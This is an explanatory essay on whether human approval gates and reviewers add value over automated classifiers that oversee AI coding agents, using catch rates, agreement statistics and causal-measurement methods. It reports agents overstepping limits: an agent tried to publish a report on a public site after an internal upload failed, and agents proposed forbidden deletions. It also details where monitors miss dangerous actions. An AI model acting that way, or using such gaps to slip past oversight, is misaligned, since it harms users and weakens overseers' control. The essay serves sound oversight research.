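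Outcomes are harder to collect. When a gate blocks an action, nobody sees what it would have done, so someone has to judge afterwards whether it was bad. The most useful cases are also very rare. In Anthropic's planted test, testers rejected only 6 of the 1,053 dangerous commands that the classifier would have allowed. At that rate, if 0.1% of proposed actions were dangerous, a company would see about six such rejections per million proposed actions. Planted tests can provide more, as long as the analyst adjusts the results to the real share of dangerous actions.

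### Information that goes unused

Guo and colleagues applied their measure to data from 5,524 people who judged whether videos were genuine or deepfakes. Participants gave a probability that each video was fake, then saw an AI model's prediction and could revise their answer. The payoff increased as the stated probability got closer to the truth. The researchers calculated the total attainable value as what an ideal decision-maker could gain from the AI's predictions, people's answers and seven visible features of each video, such as blurriness or a flickering face.

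The AI's predictions held about 65% of this value, people's initial answers about 15%, and their revised answers about 30%. Participants learned something from the AI but lost more than half of what its predictions offered. An ideal decision-maker would correct for any consistent bias in people's answers, so the loss can't be explained by overconfidence and must reflect information missing from the revised answers. A gate where a person can overrule the software has the same weakness, because the harness acts only on the person's final verdict.

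These percentages don't show how much people could add to the AI's predictions. It could be close to zero, if people noticed only what the AI had already picked up, and it can't be more than 35%, because the AI's predictions already hold 65%. It could be more than the 15% that people's answers are worth alone, because some signals are useful only in combination. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2024) gives an example equivalent to two coin tosses, where the outcome depends on whether the coins match. Either toss alone gives no information about the outcome, but together they determine it. The paper also found that participants made poor use of flickering faces, the feature the AI used best, and that seeing the AI's prediction only partly made up for this.

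ACIV is an upper limit, and real teams can fall well short of it. In another experiment, Guo and colleagues asked 421 people to estimate house prices, first alone and then with one of two AI models. The models were about equally accurate, but one had about 75% more complementary value because it used two features whose meaning the researchers had hidden from participants. Most of that extra value went unused unless the screen highlighted the features that gave the model information people lacked. Without highlighting, this model reduced people's average error by 6.2 percentage points, compared with 6.0 for the other model. The gap grew to 6.9 versus 5.3 with highlighting.

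### Catches that the classifier missed

Anthropic ran its classifier on the same dangerous commands that it showed to testers, and published enough figures to reconstruct the full table.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier alone blocked 89.0% of the commands. Blocking a command whenever either the classifier or the tester objected would have stopped 943 of them, or 89.6%. The testers therefore added about 0.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 0.2 to 1.2). The classifier added 76 points to the testers' 13.6%.

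Most of this overlap was inevitable, because a classifier that catches 89% of commands will also catch about 89% of those that humans catch, even if the two make their errors independently. With independent errors, about 127 of the testers' 143 catches would have repeated the classifier's and about 16 would have been new, but only 6 were. If the commands were independent trials, a number that low would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

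Even those six may overstate the testers' contribution, since their false-rejection rate is unknown. Testers who rejected 3% of all commands at random would catch, on average, three or four of the 116 that the classifier missed, and six or more about one time in seven.

These figures give a complementary information value when combined with the earlier example, in which a bad action does $10,000 of harm and stopping a good one loses $20. Suppose reviewers see only what the classifier allows, catch 5.2% of the bad actions (6 of 116) and reject 3% of the good ones. Their verdicts are worth the most when about 0.2% of the allowed actions are bad, which makes running everything and blocking everything equally good. Even then, the verdicts are worth only about $0.43 per action to an ideal decision-maker, less than the $0.50 a review costs. Without the classifier, the same calculation gives $2.12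 per action.

### Why people and software miss the same things

The simplest explanation is that some commands are harder for both testers and the classifier to recognise as dangerous. Suppose 80% of the commands were obvious, and testers caught 16.5% of them while the classifier caught 97%. The other 20% were subtle, and testers caught 2% while the classifier caught 57%. These invented rates reproduce both overall catch rates. If errors were independent within each group, testers would have added six catches, as they did. The result could therefore occur even if people and classifiers reason differently.

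Shared evidence is another possible cause. Amin and colleagues model what the human and the AI each know as clues drawn from a common pool, some of which the AI can't access. They measure overlap as the share of the AI's clues that the human already has. The more useful measure for an approval gate is the share of the human's clues that the software already has. Their model implies that this share rises as the AI learns more, until the only clues the human can add are those the AI can't access.

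Developers can also add automated checks for things that previously only the user might have noticed. Anthropic's classifier, for example, now checks whether a command such as `git reset --hard` would discard uncommitted work, and whether code is going to a public or a private repository.

A second opinion can be more valuable when it overlaps less with the first. Amin and colleagues imagine a disease that affects one patient in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases, wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients, and rely on separate evidence. One flag raises the chance of disease to only 6.5%, but two raise it to 83%. If treatment makes sense only above 50%, neither opinion has any value alone, because one flag isn't enough to justify treatment, but two are. A gate that blocks an action whenever either reviewer objects can't use this kind of agreement.

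People often treat overlapping evidence as independent. If an agent and its reviewer both read the same misleading file, the reviewer may take the agent's assurance as independent confirmation. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Bennouna, 2026) shows mathematically that a person who makes this mistake can become less accurate when the AI improves. People can also give the AI too little weight. In Bennouna's analysis of ChatBench, a dataset of people answering questions with help from a chatbot, AI assistance raised accuracy by 21 percentage points even though users gave its information only about a quarter of the weight it deserved.

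### A test for information missing from the record

A person can be less accurate than a program and still know something it doesn't. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, developed a statistical test for such knowledge. If X is the recorded inputs, Y the outcome and Ŷ the expert's judgement, the null hypothesis is

Y ⊥ Ŷ | X

meaning that, once X is known, the expert's judgement provides no further information about the outcome. The test works as follows:

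1. Pair up cases whose recorded inputs are identical, or as close as possible.
2. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the expert's two judgements, then calculate the expert's total error on the shuffled data.
3. Repeat this many times, and count how often the shuffled judgements do at least as well as the real ones.

If the expert can't tell the paired cases apart, swapping the judgements should improve accuracy as often as it reduces it. If the real judgements are more accurate than nearly all the shuffled ones, the expert probably used information that isn't in X.

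Alur and colleagues tested this on 3,617 emergency patients with gastrointestinal bleeding. The standard risk score uses nine inputs, such as blood pressure and pulse, but not whether the patient takes blood thinners, which a physician can ask about. The physicians admitted 99% of the patients who went on to need urgent treatment, die or be readmitted within 30 days. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have included 98% of them, with fewer unnecessary admissions. This rule was right for 60% of all patients and the physicians for 55%.

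The physicians still knew something the score left out. In 44 of 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, the physicians admitted one patient and sent the other home, and only one of the two had a bad outcome. In 42 of those 44 pairs, the patient they admitted was the one who had the bad outcome. None of the 1,000 shuffled datasets matched their record, so no algorithm that uses only those nine inputs could fully replace their judgement.

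The test requires close matches because, if paired cases differ in their recorded inputs, the expert may just be responding to that difference. When matches are imperfect, the guarantee depends on experts treating nearly identical cases in nearly the same way. The test also assumes that the judgement doesn't change the outcome, which would be wrong if admission itself made urgent treatment more likely. Alur and colleagues consider this a smaller problem in their data because a different specialist usually decided on the treatment.

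At an approval gate, X would be all of the classifier's inputs, Ŷ the reviewer's verdict and Y whether the action was bad. Close matches would be rare because two agent sessions are hardly ever alike. An analyst could instead match actions by the classifier's score, but a positive result would then show only that reviewers know something this score doesn't capture, and a better classifier might capture it from the same inputs. Anthropic's planted commands can't be used for the test because all of them were dangerous, so swapping two verdicts would never change the number of errors.

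A reviewer can pass the test and still have an ACIV of zero, since an informative answer may never change the best decision, as Shah and colleagues found with chest X-rays. The average can also hide cases where human judgement is useful. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) found that people can improve predictions for some groups of cases that look alike to an algorithm, even when the algorithm is better on average. They also found that analysts can identify these groups in advance.

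### Where people should add the most

People should add the most when the software has no access to the reason an action is bad. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied such cases with three coding agents and their automated reviewers. In one of the 128 software-maintenance tasks, a user asks the agent to delete old files from a range of experiments. The benchmark's answer key allows the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the request doesn't mention this. The agent proposes deleting someone else's files, and the automated reviewer approves.

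The three agents proposed 143 actions that went beyond what the answer key allowed. Of these, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. Yang and colleagues then added the missing rules to the requests and had the automated reviewers judge the same actions again.

| Automated reviewer | Bad actions blocked, rules unstated | Good actions blocked, rules unstated | Bad actions blocked, rules stated | Good actions blocked, rules stated |
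|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 33% | 42% | 92% | 2% |
| Codex | 8% | 10% | 74–80% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 20% | 29% | 80% | 2% |

Without the rules, all three blocked good actions at least as often as bad ones, so their verdicts barely helped to tell the two apart. More capable models didn't solve the problem. A stronger model missed 82 of Codex's 84 bad actions, compared with 77 for the usual one. For Claude Code, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to complete the reviews, which the software treats as a block.

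These results show how much a knowledgeable person could add, but no users took part, so they don't show how much people would add in practice. As in the invoice case, the prompt may not show how the rule applies to the action. For example, it may give a job's number but not its owner. The automated reviewers had the same problem. In a version of the experiment where several models used the same checking procedure, they missed 60% of forbidden job cancellations even though they were given the rules. Showing them the earlier tool outputs, which could identify a job's owner, reduced this to 4%.

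Real cases at Anthropic suggest that unclear intent is a common reason for misses. In March, an earlier version of its classifier missed 17% of the 52 "overeager" actions by Claude that Anthropic had collected. In most of the misses it examined, Anthropic found that the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't necessarily authorise a force-push, which can overwrite the project's history, but the user knows whether they meant to allow one. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* also warns that the classifier may allow risky actions when the user's intent is ambiguous.

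A person may also add information when records are incomplete. Hossain and colleagues designed their monitor to return "unknown" when it can't trace where a file's contents came from. Someone who wrote the file, or can open it, may be able to identify the source.

People can often provide this knowledge before any action reaches a gate. When Yang and colleagues reran the tasks with the rules included from the start, the agents proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs. Agents can also ask for what they need to know. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports, from Anthropic's February study, that when Claude Code paused on its own, it did so to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases and to clarify a vague request in 13%, but to get approval in only 11%.

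However, Yang and colleagues took their rules from an answer key, so the rules were complete. Real users may not think of a restriction until they see an action that breaks it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* found that users' standards for a correct result are subjective and change. An approval prompt can therefore bring out an objection that the user could not have written down beforehand.

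People have little chance to use such knowledge in a test with obviously dangerous commands, especially if, like Anthropic's testers, they aren't working on their own projects. The 0.6 percentage points measure how much people add to a classifier at spotting general dangers, where we should expect them to add the least.

In a better test, the tester would ask users what they would object to in their own projects and withhold the answers from the agent and the classifier. The tester could then plant actions that break these rules and similar actions that don't. Users might be unusually alert to rules they had just written down, so it would help to wait a few weeks before planting the actions.

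The difference could be large. Suppose one bad action in five is bad for a reason only the user knows, the classifier catches 20% of these, and users catch 30% of the ones it misses. Users would then add 4.8 percentage points to the overall catch rate from these actions alone, about eight times what Anthropic's testers added. The real share of such actions is unknown. Yang and colleagues' figure of 132 out of 143 can't be used to estimate it, because the benchmark they used deliberately contains ambiguous requests.

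## What does agreement between reviewers show?

Agreement between reviewers can be measured without knowing which actions were bad, unlike a reviewer's catch rate. Two people review the same actions separately, and an analyst counts how often their verdicts match. If the reviewers disagree about an action, either one of them is wrong or they have different standards. Matching verdicts are harder to interpret, because two people who approve almost everything will agree almost all the time.

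### Raw agreement and kappa

Raw agreement, Pₒ, is the share of actions on which both reviewers give the same verdict. Suppose two reviewers each approve 97% of actions at random, without reading them. They both approve 0.97 × 0.97 = 94.09% of the actions and both reject 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.09%, so they agree 94.2% of the time.

The rate of agreement between reviewers rises as a verdict gets rarer. Annotators in *AgentBoundary* (2026), a safety benchmark, agreed 98.6% of the time on whether an agent had misused a tool. Two people who each flagged 0.7% of cases at random would agree just as often.

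Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for chance agreement:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ)

Pₑ is how often the reviewers would agree if they kept their approval rates but gave their verdicts independently. If they approve shares a and b of the actions, Pₑ = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). Kappa is 1 when the reviewers always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. For the two random reviewers, Pₒ and Pₑ are both 94.2%, so kappa is 0.

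Fleiss' kappa does the same for larger groups. If k of n reviewers reject an action, the share of pairs of reviewers who agree about it is

[k(k − 1) + (n − k)(n − k − 1)]/[n(n − 1)]

Pₒ is the average of this share over all actions, and Pₑ is r² + (1 − r)², where r is the overall rejection rate.

Yan published enough detail to calculate kappa for the 34 people who allowed or denied every action of a simulated assistant. On the seven actions that went beyond the user's request, pairs of participants agreed 58.8% of the time, compared with 51.9% expected by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.14. Almost all of the agreement beyond chance comes from the call to the airport, which 30 of the 34 allowed. Without it, kappa is −0.02, so participants agreed no more often than chance about which of the other six actions to stop. Adding the 11 actions that the tasks required, which nearly everyone allowed,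 would raise kappa to at least 0.41. Kappa can therefore depend as much on which actions are included as on the reviewers.

### Why kappa is hard to read when rejections are rare

Suppose two reviewers see the same 100 actions and each rejects three.

| Rejections in common | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94% | −0.03 |
| 1 | 96% | 0.31 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.66 |
| 3 | 100% | 1.00 |

A single action changes kappa by about a third, so a company with a 3% rejection rate would need a very large sample to estimate kappa well.

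Kappa also falls when bad actions become rarer, even if the reviewers stay the same. If two reviewers have the same catch rate d and false-rejection rate f, and make their errors independently, then

κ = π(1 − π)(d − f)²/[r(1 − r)]

where π is the base rate. Take two people like the invented reviewer from the start, who catches 60% of bad actions and rejects about 2% of good ones. Their kappa is 0.39 if half the actions are bad and 0.13 if 1% are. With a catch rate of 13.6%, a false-rejection rate of 3% and a base rate of 0.1%, it is 0.0004, which nobody could distinguish from zero in practice.

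Agreement can be no better than chance in real data too. In *BanTMedQA* (2026), a set of medical questions in Bangla, two raters each endorsed 95% of the items they checked. They agreed on 90.4%, just under the 90.5% expected by chance, for a kappa of −0.011. In parts of the data for *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), kappa was exactly zero because one annotator gave every item the same label. Kappa would also be zero at an approval gate if one reviewer approved everything, however good the other was.

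Many researchers respond by reporting a different statistic, Gwet's AC1. It has the same form as kappa, but for two possible verdicts its chance term is 2r(1 − r), which is small when rejections are rare. The choice of statistic can change the conclusion. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists judging whether points in human-written peer reviews were correct agreed 84.7% of the time. That gives a kappa of 0.12, which is "slight" agreement on a common scale, and an AC1 of 0.81, which is "almost perfect" on the same scale.

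AC1 is a poor choice for an approval gate, because two reviewers who each approve 97% of actions at random would score 0.94. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites a warning that replacing kappa with AC1 changes the quantity being estimated rather than correcting the estimate. It is safer to publish how many actions both reviewers rejected and how many only one rejected.

### How much do people agree about agents' actions?

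In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Emre Turan, an independent researcher, reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52 among three reviewer personas, played by a language model, that labelled 125 coding-agent actions as safe, needing approval or blocked. One was cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. The cautious and strict personas had a kappa of 0.71 with each other, but only 0.42 and 0.47 with the pragmatic one.

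The pragmatic persona labelled 87 actions as safe and the cautious one 45, so they disagreed about at least 42. Turan also deliberately included many hard cases. The experiment shows that different attitudes to risk are enough to produce a kappa of about 0.5, but it does not show how much real reviewers disagree.

By contrast, three human annotators in Yan's project reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.89. They labelled 120 tools by the sensitivity of the data each handles and by whether it affects anything outside the user's environment. These labels are much easier to agree on than risk. An email tool's description makes clear that it can reach other people, but whether an agent should send a particular email depends on what the user wants. The annotators also worked from a shared set of definitions.

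Kappa ranged from 0.43 to 0.87 in several other studies with human reviewers. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), three volunteers judged whether a user had authorised each of 106 changes to emails, calendar entries and support tickets. Their kappa was 0.63. They answered "unsure" in 75 of 318 judgements, and 28 changes had no clear majority for yes or no. Approval prompts rarely offer "unsure" as an answer, so a reviewer with the same doubts would usually have to approve or reject the change anyway.

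In *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026), three experts considered 24 situations in which an agent operating a phone meets a permission request. They applied a written rule that an agent should get only the permissions its task needs. Their agreement on whether to grant the permission had a kappa of 0.87, but the kappa was 0.57 when they used finer categories. Even with the rule, they found one request ambiguous, which was for access to phone calls while the agent was looking up a contact. The lookup didn't require it, but the access would be convenient if the user then wanted to call.

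Training may also help. Experts who flagged harmful steps for *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (2025) reached a kappa of 0.82 after training and calibration with detailed guidelines. People who accepted or rejected an agent's findings in *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries* (2026) reached only 0.43. Agreement seems higher when people apply a written rule than when they judge what somebody would want, but the mix of cases also differs between these studies, so ranking them by kappa would be unreliable.

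### Three sources of disagreement

Suppose an agent asks to delete a folder of old logs. One reviewer approves the request without reading it, so the approval contains no information about the action. Another rejects it because an auditor has just asked for those logs, a fact the other reviewers should know. A third doesn't know about the auditor's request but rejects every deletion that has no backup. This reviewer has a lower tolerance for risk, and the company should decide whether to adopt it.

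Kappa can't separate these causes, but showing a reviewer the same case again can help. Kim, Kung and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Days to Minutes*, which tested an agent that assesses blood pressure and other readings from patients at home. Six clinicians graded the urgency of the readings on a four-level scale, with three clinicians per reading. Two clinicians grading the same reading agreed 59.7% of the time on average. Each clinician also graded 20 of the readings more than once and gave matching grades for 75.8% of them on average, ranging from 55% for one physician to 95% for one nurse practitioner.

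Some of the disagreement between clinicians therefore came from each person's own inconsistency. The rest probably came from lasting differences between them. They more plausibly differed in their standards than in their information about the patient, because they all had the same charts and notes. When two other clinicians agreed on a grade, one nurse practitioner gave a more urgent grade 34% of the time, and one physician did so 5% of the time.

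A company could combine repeated cases with a second step, in which reviewers tell each other what they know and then judge again.

| Source of disagreement | Same reviewer sees the case again | Reviewers share what they know |
|---|---|---|
| Inattention | Verdict often changes | Little improvement if they still don't read the request |
| Different knowledge | Verdict usually stays the same | Disagreement shrinks |
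| Different tolerance for risk | Verdict usually stays the same | Disagreement remains, and the same people are stricter |

Showing reviewers randomly chosen actions a second time would reveal little. Someone who approves everything unread is perfectly consistent, and someone who rejects 3% of actions at random will match their own earlier verdict 94.2% of the time. Repeating the actions that a reviewer rejected would reveal more. Out of 30 such actions, the random reviewer will reject only about one again, while a reviewer with settled reasons will reject most of them. The company still needs planted bad actions to identify a reviewer who approves everything.

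Reviewers may also remember a case, so it helps to wait before repeating it and to change details such as file names. A changed verdict isn't always a sign of carelessness. When Yan's assistant asked participants about 56 unrequested actions of a kind they had earlier said it should never take, they approved 24. Some may have clicked without thinking, while others may have changed their minds when they saw a specific case.

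### Agreement on the wrong answer

If twenty reviewers saw only that an agent wanted to send report.csv to the auditor, all of them would probably approve. They would agree perfectly, and the raw invoice rows would still go out. Reviewers who all reject every command containing the word "delete" and approve everything else will have a kappa of 1, even if the deletions are no more likely to be bad than the other commands. Yan's three annotators likewise read only each tool's name, description and input format, so if a description left out something the tool did, all three would have missed it.

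Kim and colleagues had two other physicians regrade 17 readings that the agent had graded at least two levels more urgent than most of the clinicians had. The original majority had called nine of them "not an issue", but neither physician gave that grade to any of the 17. After discussion, the two physicians rated all 17 as more urgent than the majority had. They could read the agent's reasoning, which may have alerted them to facts that the clinicians had overlooked or may simply have persuaded them. The company that makes the agent ran the study, which would have been more convincing if some of the physicians had not seen that reasoning.

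For *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), three experts reviewed AI agents' decisions about whether to proceed with a data analysis. The experts were unanimous at 26 of 30 checkpoints, but the paper cautions that showing they applied the correct rule "requires evidence beyond agreement alone".

### What a second reviewer adds

Some organisations require two people to approve a risky action, so that either can stop it. If both have a catch rate of d and make their errors independently, together they catch

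1 − (1 − d)²

of the bad actions. Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of planted dangerous commands, so two of them would catch 25.3%. It would take five to catch more than half. False rejections would add up too, from 3% with one reviewer to 5.9% with two and about 14% with five.

Errors are unlikely to be independent, because both reviewers see the same prompt and find the same commands hard to understand. If their verdicts on bad actions have a correlation of ρ, the pair catches

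d + d(1 − d)(1 − ρ)

A correlation (ρ) of 0.25 lowers the pair's catch rate from 25.3% to 22.4%, and a correlation of 0.5 lowers it to 19.4%. When the two reviewers have equal catch rates, ρ equals Cohen's kappa calculated on bad actions alone. So among reviewers with the same individual catch rate, pairs who disagree more about bad actions will catch more of them.

Yan's participants show how useful this kind of disagreement can be. On average, a single participant blocked about 60% of the unrequested actions and 6% of the required ones. If two randomly chosen participants had reviewed each action and either could block it, they would have blocked 80% of the unrequested actions and at most about 12% of the required ones.

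Whether a second reviewer is worth paying for depends on how correlated the two reviewers' errors are. In the earlier worked example, where a bad action does $10,000 of harm and a review costs $0.50, the first reviewer gains $0.26 per action at a base rate of 0.1%. A second reviewer who sees only what the first has approved adds $0.11 if their errors are independent. If the correlation is the same for good actions as for bad ones, the second reviewer costs more than they gain when that correlation exceeds about 0.18.

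### Double-checked medication

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check a drug before a patient receives it, so hospitals have tested two-person sign-off for decades. *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* describes a classic study that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medications with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking. The study's researchers doubted that such a small difference mattered clinically.

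In *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018) planted errors in a simulated patient's care. Seven of 21 pairs of nurses who double-checked found a dosing error, compared with 2 of 22 pairs assigned to single-checking. Double-checking helped, but two thirds of the pairs who did it still missed the error.

In a larger randomised simulation, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals gave medication, with 640 opportunities to detect an error. Nurses checking alone caught 66.3% of the errors. Two nurses who each checked separately caught 77.7%, but they would have caught 88.6% if each had missed errors independently at the single-nurse rate. The second nurse therefore added only about half as much as an independent check would have. A correlation of about 0.5 between the two nurses' misses would explain this, but so would nurses trying less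 hard when they knew someone else would check.

Nurses with less than five years of experience appeared to make less effort when a second checker followed them. They caught 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers, and double-checking gave them no significant benefit overall. Among experienced nurses, double-checking raised the share of errors caught from 63.2% to 82.5%. Double-checking took about five minutes longer for each set of medications.

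Nurses in ordinary wards rarely check independently. At a children's hospital in Sydney, observers watched 3,563 doses for which the rules required an independent double-check, and only 36 got one. For 92.5% of the doses, one nurse told the other something about what to expect, such as the name of the drug. The error rate was almost the same with a double-check as without one (72 and 71 errors per 100 doses). When double-checking was optional, doses that nurses chose to double-check had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 for those they didn't. This may be because nurses used the second check when they had a reason to, but nurses who choose to double-check may also be more careful in other ways.

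*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2020), a review of 13 studies, found too little evidence to say whether double-checking reduces errors. Only three of the studies reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from checks in which one nurse had told the other what to expect. None measured whether double-checking reduced harm to patients.

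Records of completed checks can't settle the question either. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* notes that a documented double-check may not have been independent or attentive. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation of giving opioids, staff carried out a median of only one of the seven double-check steps. Similarly, two names in an approval log don't show that both people reviewed the decision independently and attentively, especially if the second person could see that the first had already approved.

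## Do approvals and overrides lead to better outcomes?

Rejecting a bad action doesn't always prevent the harm, because the agent may do the same thing another way. To find out whether an approval gate improves outcomes, we need to compare what happens with the gate to what would have happened without it. If an action leads to harm H₁ with the gate and H₀ without it, the gate's effect is the average of H₀ − H₁, but we can't observe both values for the same action.

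*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026), a paper about bail, sorts defendants by whether they would commit a new crime under each decision a judge could make. Some would commit one only if released, some only if the judge demanded bail, some in both cases, and some in neither. Requests at an approval gate fall into the same four groups.

| | No harm if rejected | Harm if rejected |
|---|---|---|
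| Harm if approved | Rejection prevents the harm | Rejection makes no difference |
| No harm if approved | Rejection only loses the benefit | Rejection causes the harm |

A rejection could cause harm if, for example, a user refuses a backup command they don't recognise and the agent then changes the database without a backup. A catch rate counts every rejection in the top row as a success, even those that make no difference.

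Which group a request belongs to often depends on what the agent does after a rejection. Anthropic reports that when the classifier in Claude Code blocks an action, the agent usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval. But in one incident inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site before the classifier stopped it. A rejection, like a failed upload, could push an agent towards a worse alternative, so a test of a gate should count harm up to the end of the task.

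### Rejected actions have no outcome

People may notice any harm an approved action does, but nobody finds out whether a rejected action would have deleted a database or fixed a typo, because it never runs.

Suppose reviewers reject 3% of requests, and 0.1% of the actions they approve turn out to be harmful. The log doesn't show what the rejected actions would have done, so the reviewers could have prevented anywhere from none of the harmful actions (if every rejected action was harmless) to 97% of them (if every rejected action was harmful).

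A decision can determine which outcomes we get to observe, which researchers call the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody learns whether that person would have committed a crime if released. Similarly, lenders never see whether the applicants they turned down would have repaid. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) also points out that we see an outcome under only one of the possible decisions. If an approved action does harm, we still don't know whether a rejection would have prevented it.

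Comparing outcomes after different decisions doesn't show whether the decisions caused the difference. In a trial in Utah, Imai and colleagues looked at people whom an algorithm recommended releasing without bail. Police rearrested 9.8% of those whom judges released without bail and 14.0% of those who had to post cash bail. The judges may have recognised the people who were more likely to reoffend, or bail may have made some people more likely to reoffend.

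### How to measure the effect of a gate

The most direct method is to skip approval prompts in a random half of tasks and compare how much harm occurs in each half. The company could do this for reversible actions, such as edits to files that the user can restore. It should randomise whole tasks rather than single requests, because a rejection changes what the agent asks for next.

Comparing outcomes with and without approvals takes a lot of data. If 0.1% of actions are harmful and reviewers prevent 13.6% of those, the rate falls to 0.0864%. A company would need about 790,000 actions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and more if harmful actions cluster in the same tasks. The result might not apply to irreversible actions, since reviewers may be more careful with those.

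**Recording verdicts without enforcing them** is more efficient. A second person could review copies of the requests while the agent carries on, so that every action runs and its outcome is visible. With a 13.6% catch rate, a 3% rejection rate and a base rate of 0.1%, about 0.45% of the actions the reviewer rejected would be bad. The company could expect to see 20 bad actions among about 4,400 rejections, which would take about 147,000 requests. However, reviewers may take less care if they know their verdicts have no effect, and this method can't show what the agent would have done after a rejection. It would also be wrong to run an action that its owner had refused, unless the owner had agreed to this in advance.

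A company can avoid that problem by **replaying rejected actions in a sandbox**, using a copy of the user's files. A tester can also copy an agent's whole session, approve the request in one copy and reject it in the other, and let both run to the end, whereas a court can't both release and detain the same defendant. The tester should repeat this several times because the agent may act differently each time. A sandbox works well for changes to files but poorly for actions that affect other people, since it can't show, for example, how a supplier would respond to a late payment. Someone also has to decide whether the user would have wanted the result.

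In a **staggered rollout**, some teams get the gate in March and others in June. The company compares the change in harm from March to June in the two groups. A better model released in April would affect both groups, so it shouldn't distort the comparison. The company should choose the order at random, because teams that volunteer to go first may already be more careful.

The last method **compares strict and lenient reviewers**, and needs a shared queue that assigns requests to reviewers more or less at random. Suppose that strict reviewers approve 95% of requests and 0.22% of the actions they approve do harm, while lenient reviewers approve 99% and 0.30% do harm. Extending a straight line through these two points to an approval rate of 100% gives an estimate that 0.32% of actions would do harm if reviewers approved everything. The strict reviewers let through harmful actions equal to 0.21%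 of all requests (95% of 0.22%), so they stopped about 35% of the harmful actions. The estimate assumes that the harm rate keeps following this line, and the method doesn't work when users approve only their own agents' actions.

Comparing two versions of a gate is easier than comparing a gate with nothing. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) shows that random assignment can reveal the difference in error rates between two ways of deciding, even if neither rate is known. For example, if a company randomly assigns 100,000 requests to each of two approval screens, both groups should contain about the same number of harmful requests. If reviewers let through 90 harmful requests with the old screen and 70 with the new one, they must have stopped about 20 more with the new screen. The same reasoning, applied to harmless requests, gives the difference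 in false rejections.

Without an experiment, analysts have to rely on assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) considers decision-makers who know things that aren't in the records, as users often do. The data may then give only a range of possible answers. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) uses consistency among experts to help fill in the missing outcomes. At an approval gate, an analyst could count a type of request as bad if every reviewer rejects it, but any mistake the reviewers share would then become part of the data.

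### Anthropic's comparison of real sessions

Anthropic compared manual approval with its automated reviewer in real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026. It used only sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session for how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm (at least 7 on Anthropic's scale from 0 to 10) that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. Anthropic found a gap at every severity level it tested.

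This is some of the only evidence about approvals and harm in real work, but it doesn't show that automated review caused the difference. One reason is that the percentages cover only flagged sessions, and the safety systems may not flag manual and automated sessions equally often. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions in each mode and 63 in each contained serious harm. If the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 automated ones, including all the harmful ones, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally safe. Automated sessions could be flagged more often if a blocked attempt is enough to get a session flagged. If they were flagged less often, the real gap would be larger than the published one. Anthropic did not give the number of sessions or the share it flagged.

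Users also chose their own mode. Automated review was not yet the default, so the people who turned it on may have been more experienced or have used it for different work. Someone about to change a live database might prefer to approve each step, which would put more of the dangerous work in the manual group.

A person did not necessarily approve the harmful actions in the manual sessions either, because many users had standing rules that let commands run without a prompt. Automated review sets aside the broadest of these rules, so the comparison may reflect the effect of standing rules as much as people's verdicts. This matters more to anyone who wants to know what human approval contributes than to a company choosing between the two modes as people use them. Neither group shows what would have happened with no review.

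Anthropic made automated review the default in August. It could have learned more by switching a random half of accounts a month early and comparing all sessions in the two halves, including those of people who changed the setting back.

### Judges who overrule an algorithm

Courts have better data on human overrides than AI companies do. In many American courts, an algorithm estimates the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or commit a new crime, and recommends a decision to the judge, who can override it.

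*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 cases from 2016 to 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic city, where 62 judges chose between release and detention. The judges overrode the algorithm in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining. They had information the algorithm didn't use, such as a detailed description of the charges and notes from court staff.

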